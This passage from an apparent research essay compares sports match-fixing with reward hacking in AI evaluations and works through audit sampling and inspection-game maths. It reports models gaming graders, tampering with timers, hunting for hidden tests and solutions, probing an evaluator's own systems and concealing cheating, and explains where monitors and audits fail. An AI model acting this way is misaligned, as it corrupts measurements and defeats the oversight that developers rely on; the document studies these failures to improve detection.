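A model can also game a single overall mark, and a judge without a checklist has less guidance. The checklist study compares the two methods fairly cleanly because it used the same judge with and without a list. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the original model scored 78.1. Training on the judge's overall marks lowered this to 76.1, while training on checklists raised it to 84.1. For items that a program could test, such as whether a reply contains a certain letter three times, the researchers also used a program, which is much harder to game.

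On the general chat benchmark AlpacaEval, however, a conventional reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, did much better than checklists. The model trained with checklists learned from pairs of replies written in advance, so it had little chance to discover the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. The results are good evidence that specific items give better guidance, but weaker evidence that they resist gaming.

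Gunjal and colleagues let the model learn from its own scored attempts. On HealthBench, their best rubric method beat training on a single overall mark by up to 31% in relative terms. However, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the final marker, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found it easy to exploit. A 7% relative gain on multiple-choice science questions is more convincing because those questions have known answers. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell a good reply from a deliberately damaged copy, and helped the smallest judges most. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of rubrics to train a model for open-ended tasks and reported better creative writing with no loss in reasoning.

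A list may be safer when the judge uses it to reach one overall mark than when each item earns a separate reward. Gunjal and colleagues got better results with the single mark. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the judge mark the same criteria as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the lost quality, slightly more than grouping them without changing their wording. But a single mark leaves no record of which items passed, and Mahmoud and colleagues needed that record to find the wrong ones.

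## Whether small outcomes are corrupted more than whole results

People worry that small outcomes are easier to corrupt than whole results, that the corruption is harder to notice, and that it happens more often. The sports cases mostly support the first two claims. A bowler can overstep alone, and Clase's own catcher noticed nothing unusual. But ease and concealment don't show that fixers choose small outcomes more often, because a fix that is easy to carry out and hide may still earn too little to be worth attempting.

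### When a fix pays

Let $G$ be what a fixer expects to win, $C$ the cost of arranging the fix, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $L$ the loss if that happens. The fix pays when

$$G > C + pL$$

A small fix usually has a lower $C$ and a lower $p$ than a large one. It can still be a bad deal, because bookmakers can keep $G$ low by limiting the stakes they accept.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fixer can bribe a footballer to get a yellow card. Bookmakers offer 4 to 1 on the card but will accept only £1,000 in total bets on it. The fixer could instead bribe five players to lose the match, which works 80% of the time. Bookmakers will take £200,000 on the result at even money.

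| | Yellow card | Lost match |
|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings ($G$) | £4,000 | £120,000 |
| Bribes ($C$) | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| Chance of getting caught ($p$) | 2% | 10% |
| Loss if caught ($L$) | £150,000 | £400,000 |
| Expected profit | −£1,000 | £30,000 |

Fixing the yellow card is cheaper, more certain and less risky than fixing the result, but the fixer loses money on a £1,000 bet. If bookmakers accepted £2,000, the same fix would make an expected profit of £3,000. Baseball's $200 limit on single-pitch bets works in the same way, by keeping the winnings too small to cover the bribe. The limit works less well when the player wants no bribe, because with $C$ at zero even the £1,000 bet on the card makes an expected profit of £1,000.

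A fixer also has to repeat small fixes to earn much, and the risk accumulates. If each fixed yellow card carries a 2% risk of being caught, a fixer who arranges 20 has a 33% chance of being caught at least once.

### Suspicious bets by market

Van Rompuy (2015), in *The Odds of Match Fixing*, tested the claim about frequency with records from Sportradar, which bought the tennis scores and also monitors betting for signs of fixing. Between May 2009 and November 2014, Sportradar's system identified 1,625 football matches as probably manipulated, less than 1% of those it monitored. Of the 1,468 with data on the types of bet, only six (0.4%) had suspicious side bets, which are bets on events such as cards, corners, penalties and named goalscorers. In all six, bets on the result, the winning margin or the number of goals looked suspicious too.

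Van Rompuy's explanation is that fixers need markets that can absorb large bets without attracting attention. Figures from the betting exchange Betfair for 120 English Premier League matches in early 2014 show that the side markets were small.

| Type of bet | Share of turnover | Average turnover per match |
|---|---|---|
| Result and total goals | 86% | £6.1 million |
| Handicaps and other bets on the score | 12% | £880,000 |
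| Goalscorers | 0.95% | £68,000 |
| Cards | 0.32% | £23,000 |
| Corners | 0.24% | £17,000 |
| Penalties | 0.03% | £2,400 |

Betfair counts both sides of a bet, so a single £10,000 bet on a card would have nearly doubled the turnover on cards for an average match. That October, it offered side bets on only about a tenth of football matches. However, Betfair is one company, and Asian bookmakers, who accept large anonymous bets, took most of the money bet on football.

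*The Availability of Sports Betting Products*, a later study, found a larger share of suspicious betting in side markets, at 5% for football. The consultancy H2 Gambling Capital produced the study for the International Betting Integrity Association, a monitoring body whose members are betting companies. H2 expected cards and corners to attract about $70 billion of the $570 billion bet on football in 2024, or 12%. If those shares are typical, a dollar bet on a side market was less than half as likely to be suspicious as a dollar bet on a main one. In basketball, the association's members reported 59 suspicious matches out of about 360,000 between 2017 and 2023, and none involved bets on a player's performance.

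Focus Gaming News' *IBIA report shows rise in suspicious betting alerts* gives 300 alerts for 2025, the most since 2020, and IBIA counted another 70 in the first quarter of 2026. Both sources break the alerts down by sport, not by type of bet, so they don't show whether small outcomes are corrupted more than whole results.

Companies with a commercial stake in these findings decided what to monitor, although that does not make the counts wrong. Van Rompuy's report names no funder, but the Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, says that the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, produced it for the German Olympic committee. Sportradar supplied the report's data and also sells live match data to bookmakers. *Below the radar*, by Brown, Auclair and colleagues, says that this live data includes the next corner or yellow card, and that Sportradar's annual report acknowledges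 significant revenue from unlicensed gambling. IBIA's study recommends that regulators allow more kinds of bet, from which its members would profit.

A bigger problem is that the data omit fixes that nobody noticed. Sportradar monitored side markets in only some competitions because it thought fixers were unlikely to use them. All six matches with suspicious side bets also had other suspicious bets, so the data may contain no pure spot-fixes.

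Sportradar's system would have had to be about 240 times worse at detecting fixes with side bets for them to have been as common as other fixes, which is hard to believe. IBIA's 5% requires only a 19-fold difference, which seems plausible because a bet of a few hundred pounds on a corner is so hard to notice. The gamblers around Clase allegedly won $96,000 on two pitches in June 2023, and any count of suspicious bets made before the 2025 inquiry would probably have missed them. The counts of match-fixing could also be too high. Sorbonne-ICSS (2014), a study of sports manipulation by a Paris university and the International Centre for Sport Security, warns against confusing suspected fixes with established ones.

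The football figures are reasonably good evidence that most of the money in fixing comes from whole results, but weaker evidence of how common each kind of fix is. They also may not apply to tennis, where one player can deliberately lose a match as easily as a set, and where Sargsyan's network fixed many of both.

Regulators have reached different conclusions. When Van Rompuy surveyed them in 2015, France allowed bets only on final results and on phases of a game, and Germany banned bets on individual actions. The French regulator also refused bets on sports such as gymnastics, because judges' marks seemed too easy to manipulate. The UK Gambling Commission had found no type of bet with an unusual number of integrity cases, and imposed no such limits. Spain had dropped its list of permitted bets and Italy had loosened its own, partly to keep customers with licensed bookmakers. Van Rompuy found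 no clear evidence for most of the restrictions.

In *Het bestrijden van matchfixing vraagt meer dan symboolpolitiek*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, Van Rompuy (2016) argued that national bans on certain bets were pointless, since fixers could place the same bets elsewhere, and noted that few spot-fixes were known outside cricket. Laurent Vidal, who led the Sorbonne-ICSS study, took the opposite view, saying that more complex bets were generally more dangerous. But Van Rompuy points out that, according to the same study, the small sums in side markets reduced the threat.

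### Attacks on a whole AI score

Fixing a football match usually takes more people than fixing a yellow card, but this pattern doesn't always hold in software. An agent that wants to pass 20 visible tests dishonestly might have to write 20 special cases, or it might need only one change to the code that reports the result, in which case the whole score is easier to corrupt than the separate tests.

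METR documented attacks of this kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to speed up a program, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. It gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested the rates might differ because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. That would fit the hypothesis that corruption is easier when the parties know exactly what will count.

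Asking the model to behave made little difference. Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task with different prompts.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, used a language model to look for cheating and found it in all ten of o3's runs on a task about speeding up training. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced cheating to three runs in ten.

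Cheating on this scale can make the main result of an evaluation almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
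|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

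Copying a complete solution also corrupts the whole result, because the copied code passes every test. Rogero reports that Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the database where the version-control software stores its files, and finally the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

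*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar pattern in hacking tasks. A model succeeds by finding a hidden string of characters, so a leaked string gives away the whole result. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

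It is still unclear whether models attack whole results more often than single checks, because none of these studies compared the two in the same runs. In ImpossibleBench, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for individual tests. In rubric training with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the new passes late in training were wrong. What a model attacks probably depends on what it can access. An agent that can edit files can attack the code that reports the result, whereas a model that only writes text usually has to persuade the grader with its answer.

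### Six cases and five properties

The properties in the original hypothesis fit the sports cases better than the AI ones.

| Case | One party controls it | It costs the main result little | It often happens innocently | Few people watch closely | The parties know what will count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir's no-ball | Yes | Yes, one run | Yes, several times a day | No, it was on television | Yes |
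| A sold service game | Nearly, by double-faulting | Partly, since it lowers the chance of winning | Yes, one in five for a strong server | Yes, often with no spectators | Yes |
| Clase's pitch | Mostly, but the batter may swing | Yes, one ball | Yes, about a third of pitches are balls | No, it was on television | Yes |
| A unit test | Yes, if the agent can read or edit it | No, it can decide the whole reward | Yes, weak tests pass wrong code | Yes | Only if the test is visible |
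| A step reward | Mostly, if the grader is easy to fool | No, it changes the score | Yes, sound answers also include restatement | Yes | Partly, through trial and error |
| A rubric item | Mostly, if the judge is easy to fool | No, it adds to the score | Yes, judges make ordinary mistakes | Yes | Partly, through trial and error |

Large audiences did not protect cricket or baseball, so what an inspector can recognise seems to matter more than how many people are looking.

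In all six cases, the small outcome often happens without any corruption, but the same is often true of whole results. Every tennis match has a loser, so a deliberate defeat can look as ordinary as a deliberate double fault. The defeat is more suspicious only if the loser was a strong favourite.

The two fields differ most clearly in the second property. Gaming one check raises an AI system's overall score if the check carries any weight, so the system doesn't have to protect that score.

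### Where the comparison with sport fails

A bettor is paid by a bookmaker outside the game, who can limit the payout on any one event. An AI system in training gets its reward from the check itself. The developer sets the size of that reward through the weight on each check and the rule for combining scores, and a low weight seems at first to work like a betting limit.

But a low weight gives much weaker protection. In the inequality, the footballer's yellow card was a bad deal because of the bribe and the risk of getting caught. A model in training pays no bribe, and a trick that fails usually just earns a low score. With $C$ and $pL$ both near zero, a tiny $G$ is enough, so a stock disclaimer can be worth learning even if it adds only a point or two to each answer's score.

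Training also reinforces tricks that work. If a model finds a trick by chance once in 1,000 attempts, it will find it about ten times in 10,000, and each success makes the model more likely to use the trick again. A human fixer who ran even a small risk of arrest on each of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly be arrested.

Developers can raise $pL$ by penalising the cheating they detect, but the penalty may teach models to hide their cheating. Rogero cites research in which models penalised for their written reasoning learned to conceal it and kept cheating. Fixers also learn to hide, as Sargsyan's associates did by splitting their bets, but they have to work out how to do it themselves.

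AI evaluations also have no betting market that could reveal cheating. FanDuel could flag Ortiz's pitch from the bets alone, but an AI evaluator has to look for cheating in the work itself. AISI built a language-model monitor to do this, and treats the measured rates as minimums because the monitor probably misses some cases. Asking the models was unreliable because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

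A model can game a check without intending to. Prosecutors could point to texts and payments in their case against Clase, but a model that has learned which phrases score well may leave no equivalent evidence. But an evaluator can read everything the model did and run it again on the same task with different tests, while a pitch can't be repeated under the same conditions.

### Records that expose cheating

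A serious objection to the claim that small outcomes are harder to police is that a contest made of many small outcomes leaves a detailed record. Cheating can show up as a pattern in that record even when no single item looks suspicious. Better records raise $p$ in the inequality.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had changed their pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests. Correcting one wrong answer is a very small change, and nobody could identify a cheating teacher from it. But a teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets, and that repetition can reveal the cheating.

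The method combined two kinds of evidence. One was an unusual rise in a class's scores that disappeared the next year, since pupils who had really learned the material should have kept much of the gain. The other was the string of answers each pupil gave. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, using information such as past scores, and then looked for patterns that were very unlikely without cheating:

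- many pupils in a class giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions
- answers across the class matching more closely than the pupils' abilities would explain
- pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Suppose a pupil has a 40% chance of giving a particular answer to each of six questions, independently. The chance of giving all six is $0.4^6$, or about 1 in 244, so a class of 25 will usually have no such pupil. If 15 pupils have the same six answers, chance is not a plausible explanation. If the answers are all correct, good teaching might explain them, so it helps to check whether the gains last.

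Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and a later retest of suspected classes supported their method of detecting it. If the schools had kept only total scores, investigators would have seen sudden gains but not matching answers, and could easily have mistaken some good teachers for cheats.

The estimate is a minimum because the method finds careless cheating most easily. A teacher who changed only a few answers, and different ones for each pupil, would leave a much fainter pattern. That teacher would also gain less, so detailed records can limit the damage even when they don't expose the cheat.

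The same approach should work for AI checks when the cheating leaves a pattern. Hundreds of replies that pass a safety item with the same stock sentence resemble a block of identical answers. An agent that passes every visible test but fails half the held-out ones is suspicious, even if each line of its code looks reasonable. A developer who keeps only the final score loses this evidence, and the detailed record is useful only if the agent can't edit it.

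## How audits should sample small checks

Detailed records expose cheating only if somebody reads them, and AI evaluations usually produce too many to read in full. A developer might grade every new version of a model on all of HealthBench's tens of thousands of criteria. An auditor with a limited budget has to decide how many checks to inspect, which ones, and how much of the surrounding work to read.

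### How many checks to draw

Suppose a share $f$ of all checks is corrupted and an auditor draws $n$ of them at random. Each draw misses the corrupted checks with probability $1-f$, so the chance of drawing at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of checks are corrupted, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one corrupted check, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. The size of the collection hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 299 checks are about as informative for a collection of two million as for one of 20,000.

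An inspector who draws a corrupted check may still not recognise it. If detection power is $d$, each draw catches corruption with probability $fd$, and the formula becomes $1-(1-fd)^n$.

| Detection power | Checks needed for a 95% chance of a catch, if 1% are corrupted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 20% | 1,497 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

The last row roughly describes the position of Bo Naylor, who noticed nothing unusual about the seven disputed Clase pitches he caught. He would probably have learned little from catching more.

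A clean audit is also easy to misread when inspectors miss many corrupted checks. If they recognise every corrupted check, finding none in a sample of 299 rules out a corruption rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If they recognise only one in five, the same result rules out only rates above 5%.

Random samples are much better at finding common corruption than rare corruption. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that auditors who inspect a random tenth of a private collection will draw at least one bad item more than 99% of the time if 50 items are bad, but only 10% of the time if one is. A random sample should therefore find a stock disclaimer that a model adds to thousands of replies, but it will probably miss a single special case in one program.

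### Single checks or whole runs

Checks come in groups. A run, meaning an agent's attempt at one task, might have 20 unit tests. An auditor can either sample tests from many runs or read a few runs from start to finish.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 runs contain corruption, and each run has 20 checks. The auditor can inspect 300 checks, the equivalent of 15 whole runs. The table shows the chance of catching at least one corrupted check, first with perfect inspectors and then with more realistic ones, who recognise 20% of corrupted checks seen alone and 90% of corrupted runs read in full.

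| Bad checks in each corrupted run | 300 single checks, perfect inspectors | 15 whole runs, perfect inspectors | 300 single checks, 20% power | 15 whole runs, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 3% | 13% |
| 5 | 53% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| 20 | 95% | 14% | 45% | 13% |

With perfect inspectors, sampling single checks is never worse than sampling whole runs and can be much better. Both methods find the same number of bad checks on average, which is 0.75 if each corrupted run has five. But an auditor who samples whole runs usually finds none and occasionally finds five at once, when one would have been enough to raise the alarm.

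In return, auditors who review whole runs get context. A line of code that handles one input separately might be a reasonable precaution, but it looks much worse if the log shows that the agent had just opened the test file and copied that input. Because this context makes bad checks easier to detect, whole runs in the table are four times as effective as single checks when each corrupted run has one bad check, and about equally effective when each has five.

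Counting 15 runs as the same amount of work as 300 checks probably also makes sampling single checks look better than it is. An inspector has to understand a task before judging any part of it, and 300 checks drawn at random would come from well over 200 different runs.

Sometimes an auditor needs to compare how the same check was passed in other runs. A sentence that advises the user to see a doctor looks harmless in one reply. If the auditor pulls up 200 replies that passed the same rubric item and finds the identical sentence in most of them, the repetition may be a sign of gaming, much like the matching blocks of answers in Chicago's classrooms.

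The choice between sampling single checks and whole runs therefore depends on how recognisable the corruption is. An empty answer that a judge has marked as correct is obvious by itself, so the budget is better spent on single checks. Whole runs make more sense for a suspicious repair to a large program. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect can sample single checks and read the full run whenever one looks doubtful.

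### Small errors that change the result

Financial auditors have long had to decide how closely to check small items. One common method is to sample invoices in proportion to their value. The auditor draws individual pounds at random from the total and inspects the invoice each one belongs to. In accounts of £1 million, 100 draws are almost certain to hit an invoice for £100,000 but have only a 1 in 200 chance of hitting one for £50.

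This is sensible if the worry is that the total is badly wrong, because a few £50 errors can't cause that. The method also works against many small errors. If a fraudster enters 1,000 false £50 invoices, the invoices make up 5% of the money, and 100 draws will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. An auditor could sample rubric items in the same way, with a 10-point item twice as likely to be drawn as a 5-point one.

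The weakness is that a small error can have large consequences. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, warned companies and their auditors about this. Their example was a company whose errors overstated its income by 4%. A popular rule of thumb treated any error below 5% as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. The staff accepted the rule as a starting point but said that relying on it exclusively had no basis in accounting literature or law.

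The bulletin lists small misstatements that could well matter, including those that turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, earn managers a bonus, or conceal an unlawful transaction. Under the bulletin, auditors should also consider errors both separately and together. Intent does not make an error material, but it can be strong evidence that the error is material, since managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably expect investors to care about it.

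A small change can decide the result of an AI evaluation, just as it can turn a reported loss into a profit. Under an all-must-pass rule, a single failing test fails the whole run, and on SWE-bench Verified a few wrong passes separated the top two agents. An auditor should therefore look harder at runs that only just passed and at scores just above an important threshold, such as the one a developer sets for releasing a model.

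These are also the places where people are most tempted to cheat. Jacob and Levitt found in *Rotten Apples* that even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often teachers cheated, and that incentive systems with bright-line rules may be especially likely to encourage cheating. An auditor who never inspects anything worth less than 5% creates such a rule. The SEC's staff thought investors would care if a company misstated its earnings by just under the threshold.

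### Separate plans for large and slight defects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a harder version of the same problem. Its inspectors check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from declared stores, and a country that wanted 8 kg could empty a few containers or take a little from many.

The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* distinguishes three kinds of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item. In a partial defect, some fraction remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. To decide how many items to verify, the agency uses

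$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

rounded up, where $N$ is the number of items, $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and $D$ is the smallest number of defective items that would add up to the amount of concern.

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers of 2 kg each, and inspectors want a 90% chance of selecting at least one defective container if 8 kg is missing. The formula gives very different sample sizes depending on how the material was taken.

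| Taken from each affected container | Containers affected ($D$) | Containers to verify ($n$) |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg | 4 | 438 |
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 135 |
| 0.04 kg | 200 | 12 |

If four containers are empty, inspectors must check 438, nearly half the store, to detect the loss, but a quick, crude instrument is enough. If 200 containers are each 2% short, inspectors need to check only 12 to detect the shortfall, but they need a very precise measurement. Using the precise method on all 438 would be wasteful, and the crude one would miss a 2% shortfall, so the agency divides its sample among several methods of measurement.

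Its glossary also separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it, which corresponds to detection power. Typical plans aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, but according to the glossary, inspectors may fall short of these levels if their measurements can miss a defect.

Defects in AI evaluations fall into similar groups. A test runner that reports success without running any tests is a gross defect, and a program can check every run for it. Code that works for most inputs but has special cases for two tests is closer to a partial defect, and held-out tests should expose it. A judge that gives padded replies slightly too much credit resembles a bias defect, and an auditor needs experts to mark a small sample carefully to detect it.

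Even experts may be unable to tell that any one reply got slightly too much credit. *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, a study of IAEA inspections, considers adding up the differences between declared and measured amounts across all verified items, because this detects slight falsification better than testing each item separately.

Averaging also helps an auditor detect gaming of a rubric judge. Suppose the judge's scores randomly differ from an expert's by about 0.1 in either direction, and gaming adds 0.03 to each. The extra 0.03 is undetectable in a single score, but over 100 replies the random differences average out to about 0.01, which makes it detectable. The auditor also has to compare the judge's scores with the expert's on ordinary replies, in case the judge scores all replies too high.

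### How often to audit each kind of check

Ordinary quality control is a poor model for an audit because it deals with accidental faults, such as a bad bolt in a box, whereas a cheat may choose a box because the inspector rarely opens it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that deals with this problem. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and treats the inspected party as someone who can manipulate the data and responds to the inspector's plan.

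Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives an example from public transport. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, while a passenger without one pays a fine only if inspected. The two choices cost the same on average when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, the operator needs to check one passenger in 20.

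Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this rule. In theory, fines should have covered the cost of the ticket inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they recovered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any checks began. An AI audit has the same weakness if the model can tell an audited task from an ordinary one, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in the quick experiments with tempting shortcuts.

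The fare calculation is a special case of the earlier rule that a fix pays when $G > C + pL$. A model that games a check has almost no cost $C$. Its chance of getting caught, $p$, is the audit rate $a$ multiplied by detection power $d$. Gaming therefore stops paying when $adL$ is at least as large as $G$, which gives a minimum audit rate of

$$a = \frac{G}{dL}$$

The rate can be very different for different checks. Suppose the penalty is 100 units of reward in each case.

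| Example | Gain | Detection power | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special case for one of many equally weighted tests | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| A padded chain of reasoning steps | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A fluent reply that omits the crucial advice | 20 | 0.1 | 200% |

(The gains and powers are invented.)

Even if the auditor read every reply, the expected penalty would be only 10, against a gain of 20, so auditing alone can't deter this kind of gaming. The developer has to change the check. Cutting the gain to 5 would lower the necessary audit rate to 50%, which is possible but expensive. A question that only a correct reply could answer might raise detection power enough to make auditing practical.

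Karamuk and colleagues use a slightly different version of the rule, in which a cheat who is caught forfeits the gain $G$ and also receives a sanction $R$, so the probability of detection must be at least $G/(G+R)$. The two versions agree if $L$ includes both losses. The sanction must be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least 19 times if it is 5%.

Given these rates, a uniform audit would waste effort by inspecting the one-test special case far too often and the padded reasoning too rarely. Avenhaus notes that in models of arms control, inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations also concentrate there. An auditor who finds a lot of cheating in the heavily inspected group therefore shouldn't conclude that the inspections have failed.

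False alarms make deterrence harder. If inspectors wrongly penalise honest work at a rate $\alpha$, honesty carries some risk as well, and only the difference between $d$ and $\alpha$ gives a reason to be honest. The minimum rate becomes

$$a = \frac{G}{(d-\alpha)L}$$

If gaming a check gains 1, the penalty is 100, and an inspector flags 10% of the gamed checks they audit, then auditing 10% of checks is enough to deter gaming, provided the inspector never flags honest work. If they wrongly flag 5% of the honest checks they audit, the necessary audit rate rises to 20%. If they flag honest and gamed work equally often, no audit rate will deter gaming.

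### What a penalty can mean for a model

Unlike a fare dodger, who knows about the fine before boarding the tram, a model in training usually has no advance information about penalties. It learns only from the rewards it receives, so the penalty has to be a lower reward.

The obvious penalty is to cancel the reward for any run in which an auditor finds gaming. Whether this is enough depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose an agent can pass 19 of 20 tests honestly and could game the last one, and that detection power is 0.5.

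| Scoring | Honest reward | Gamed reward | Reward if caught | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| All must pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 200% |
| All must pass, with a fine | 0 | 1 | −9 | 20% |

Under proportional scoring, the agent risks 0.95 of honestly earned reward to gain another 0.05, so an occasional audit is enough to deter gaming. Under all-must-pass scoring, honest work earns zero, and so does gaming that an auditor catches, so cancelling the reward can't deter it. The developer needs to impose a penalty below zero, and a large one if audits are rare. However, some training procedures rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so a penalty of 1,000 may have little more effect than a penalty of 10.

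Rare audits create another problem, which the formula doesn't capture because it uses averages. Suppose a model finds a trick and uses it 50 times early in training, while auditors inspect 1% of runs with a detection power of 0.9. They have a 36% chance of catching the trick at least once. In the other 64% of cases, training will only have rewarded the trick, and the model may be using it constantly by the time an auditor notices. The calculated rates are best treated as minimums, with more frequent audits at the start of training.

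Penalties can also make cheating harder to detect by teaching models to hide it. A developer can guard against this by keeping at least one detection method out of training and using it only to measure how much gaming remains.

In an evaluation after training, the model gains and loses nothing. The penalty falls on its developer, who might lose a place on a leaderboard or have to delay a release or retrain the model. Unlike a model that learns only from its rewards, a developer can also respond to an announced audit.

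Announcing the plan can help the inspector. In the arms-control model that Avenhaus describes, an inspector who might raise false alarms can't rule out some cheating if both sides choose at the same time, but can induce the other side to behave legally by credibly committing to a policy in advance. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies a limited number of inspections spread over time, and shows that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. A benchmark's maintainers could therefore publish their audit rate, but they should keep secret the dates, the selected checks, and whether the audit budget has run out.

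### Lessons from real audits

Chicago's retest is still a model of how to choose some classrooms on suspicion and others at random. Arne Duncan, the new head of Chicago's public schools, had read Jacob and Levitt's research and invited them to help design the audit. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, they retested 117 classrooms in spring 2002, a few weeks after the original exam.

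In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) found that scores fell sharply on a retest in classrooms their method had marked as likely cheats. Gains lasted in classrooms that had improved greatly without suspicious answers, and in classrooms chosen at random.

The comparison groups make the result convincing. The random classrooms show that scores didn't drop everywhere because pupils cared less about a second test, and the classrooms with large but honest-looking gains show that the suspect classrooms' gains didn't fade just because they were partly luck. If Jacob and Levitt had retested only the suspect classrooms, they could not have ruled out either explanation.

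OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had no random group. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company selected 138 of the 500 problems because its o3 model did not reliably solve them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each selected problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Most of these had tests that required details the problem description did not ask for. In one, the tests imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

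The 59.4% is not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be flawed. The overall rate could be anywhere from 16%, if the other 362 problems were all sound, to 89%, if they were all flawed. A small random sample would have narrowed this range. Had OpenAI reviewed 50 of the remaining problems at random and found no flaws, it could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 21% of the benchmark was flawed.

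Reviewing problems that a model kept failing was also more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too weak. A weak test makes a problem easier to pass, so most of the weak tests would have been among the problems OpenAI didn't review.

In the same article OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and that AI agents and human engineers then examined the flagged tasks separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

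That estimate assumes that the other 445 tasks are sound. Some may not be, because the engineers' most common label was not "not broken" for any flagged task, and a filter that almost never raises a false alarm may be too strict about what it flags. The engineers also selected weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the cases of the flaw that matters most for gaming.

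Some auditors have started to examine what agents do as well as the tests they face. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the logs from several benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, including 1,634 logs from three of them.

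The search found agents that had typed plausible numbers into their code to pass tests. In eight cases, an agent had come across the answer to a task online, although not every agent used it. The review also found a mistake in the official agent for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. The agent came with worked examples that included actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded that agent's results.

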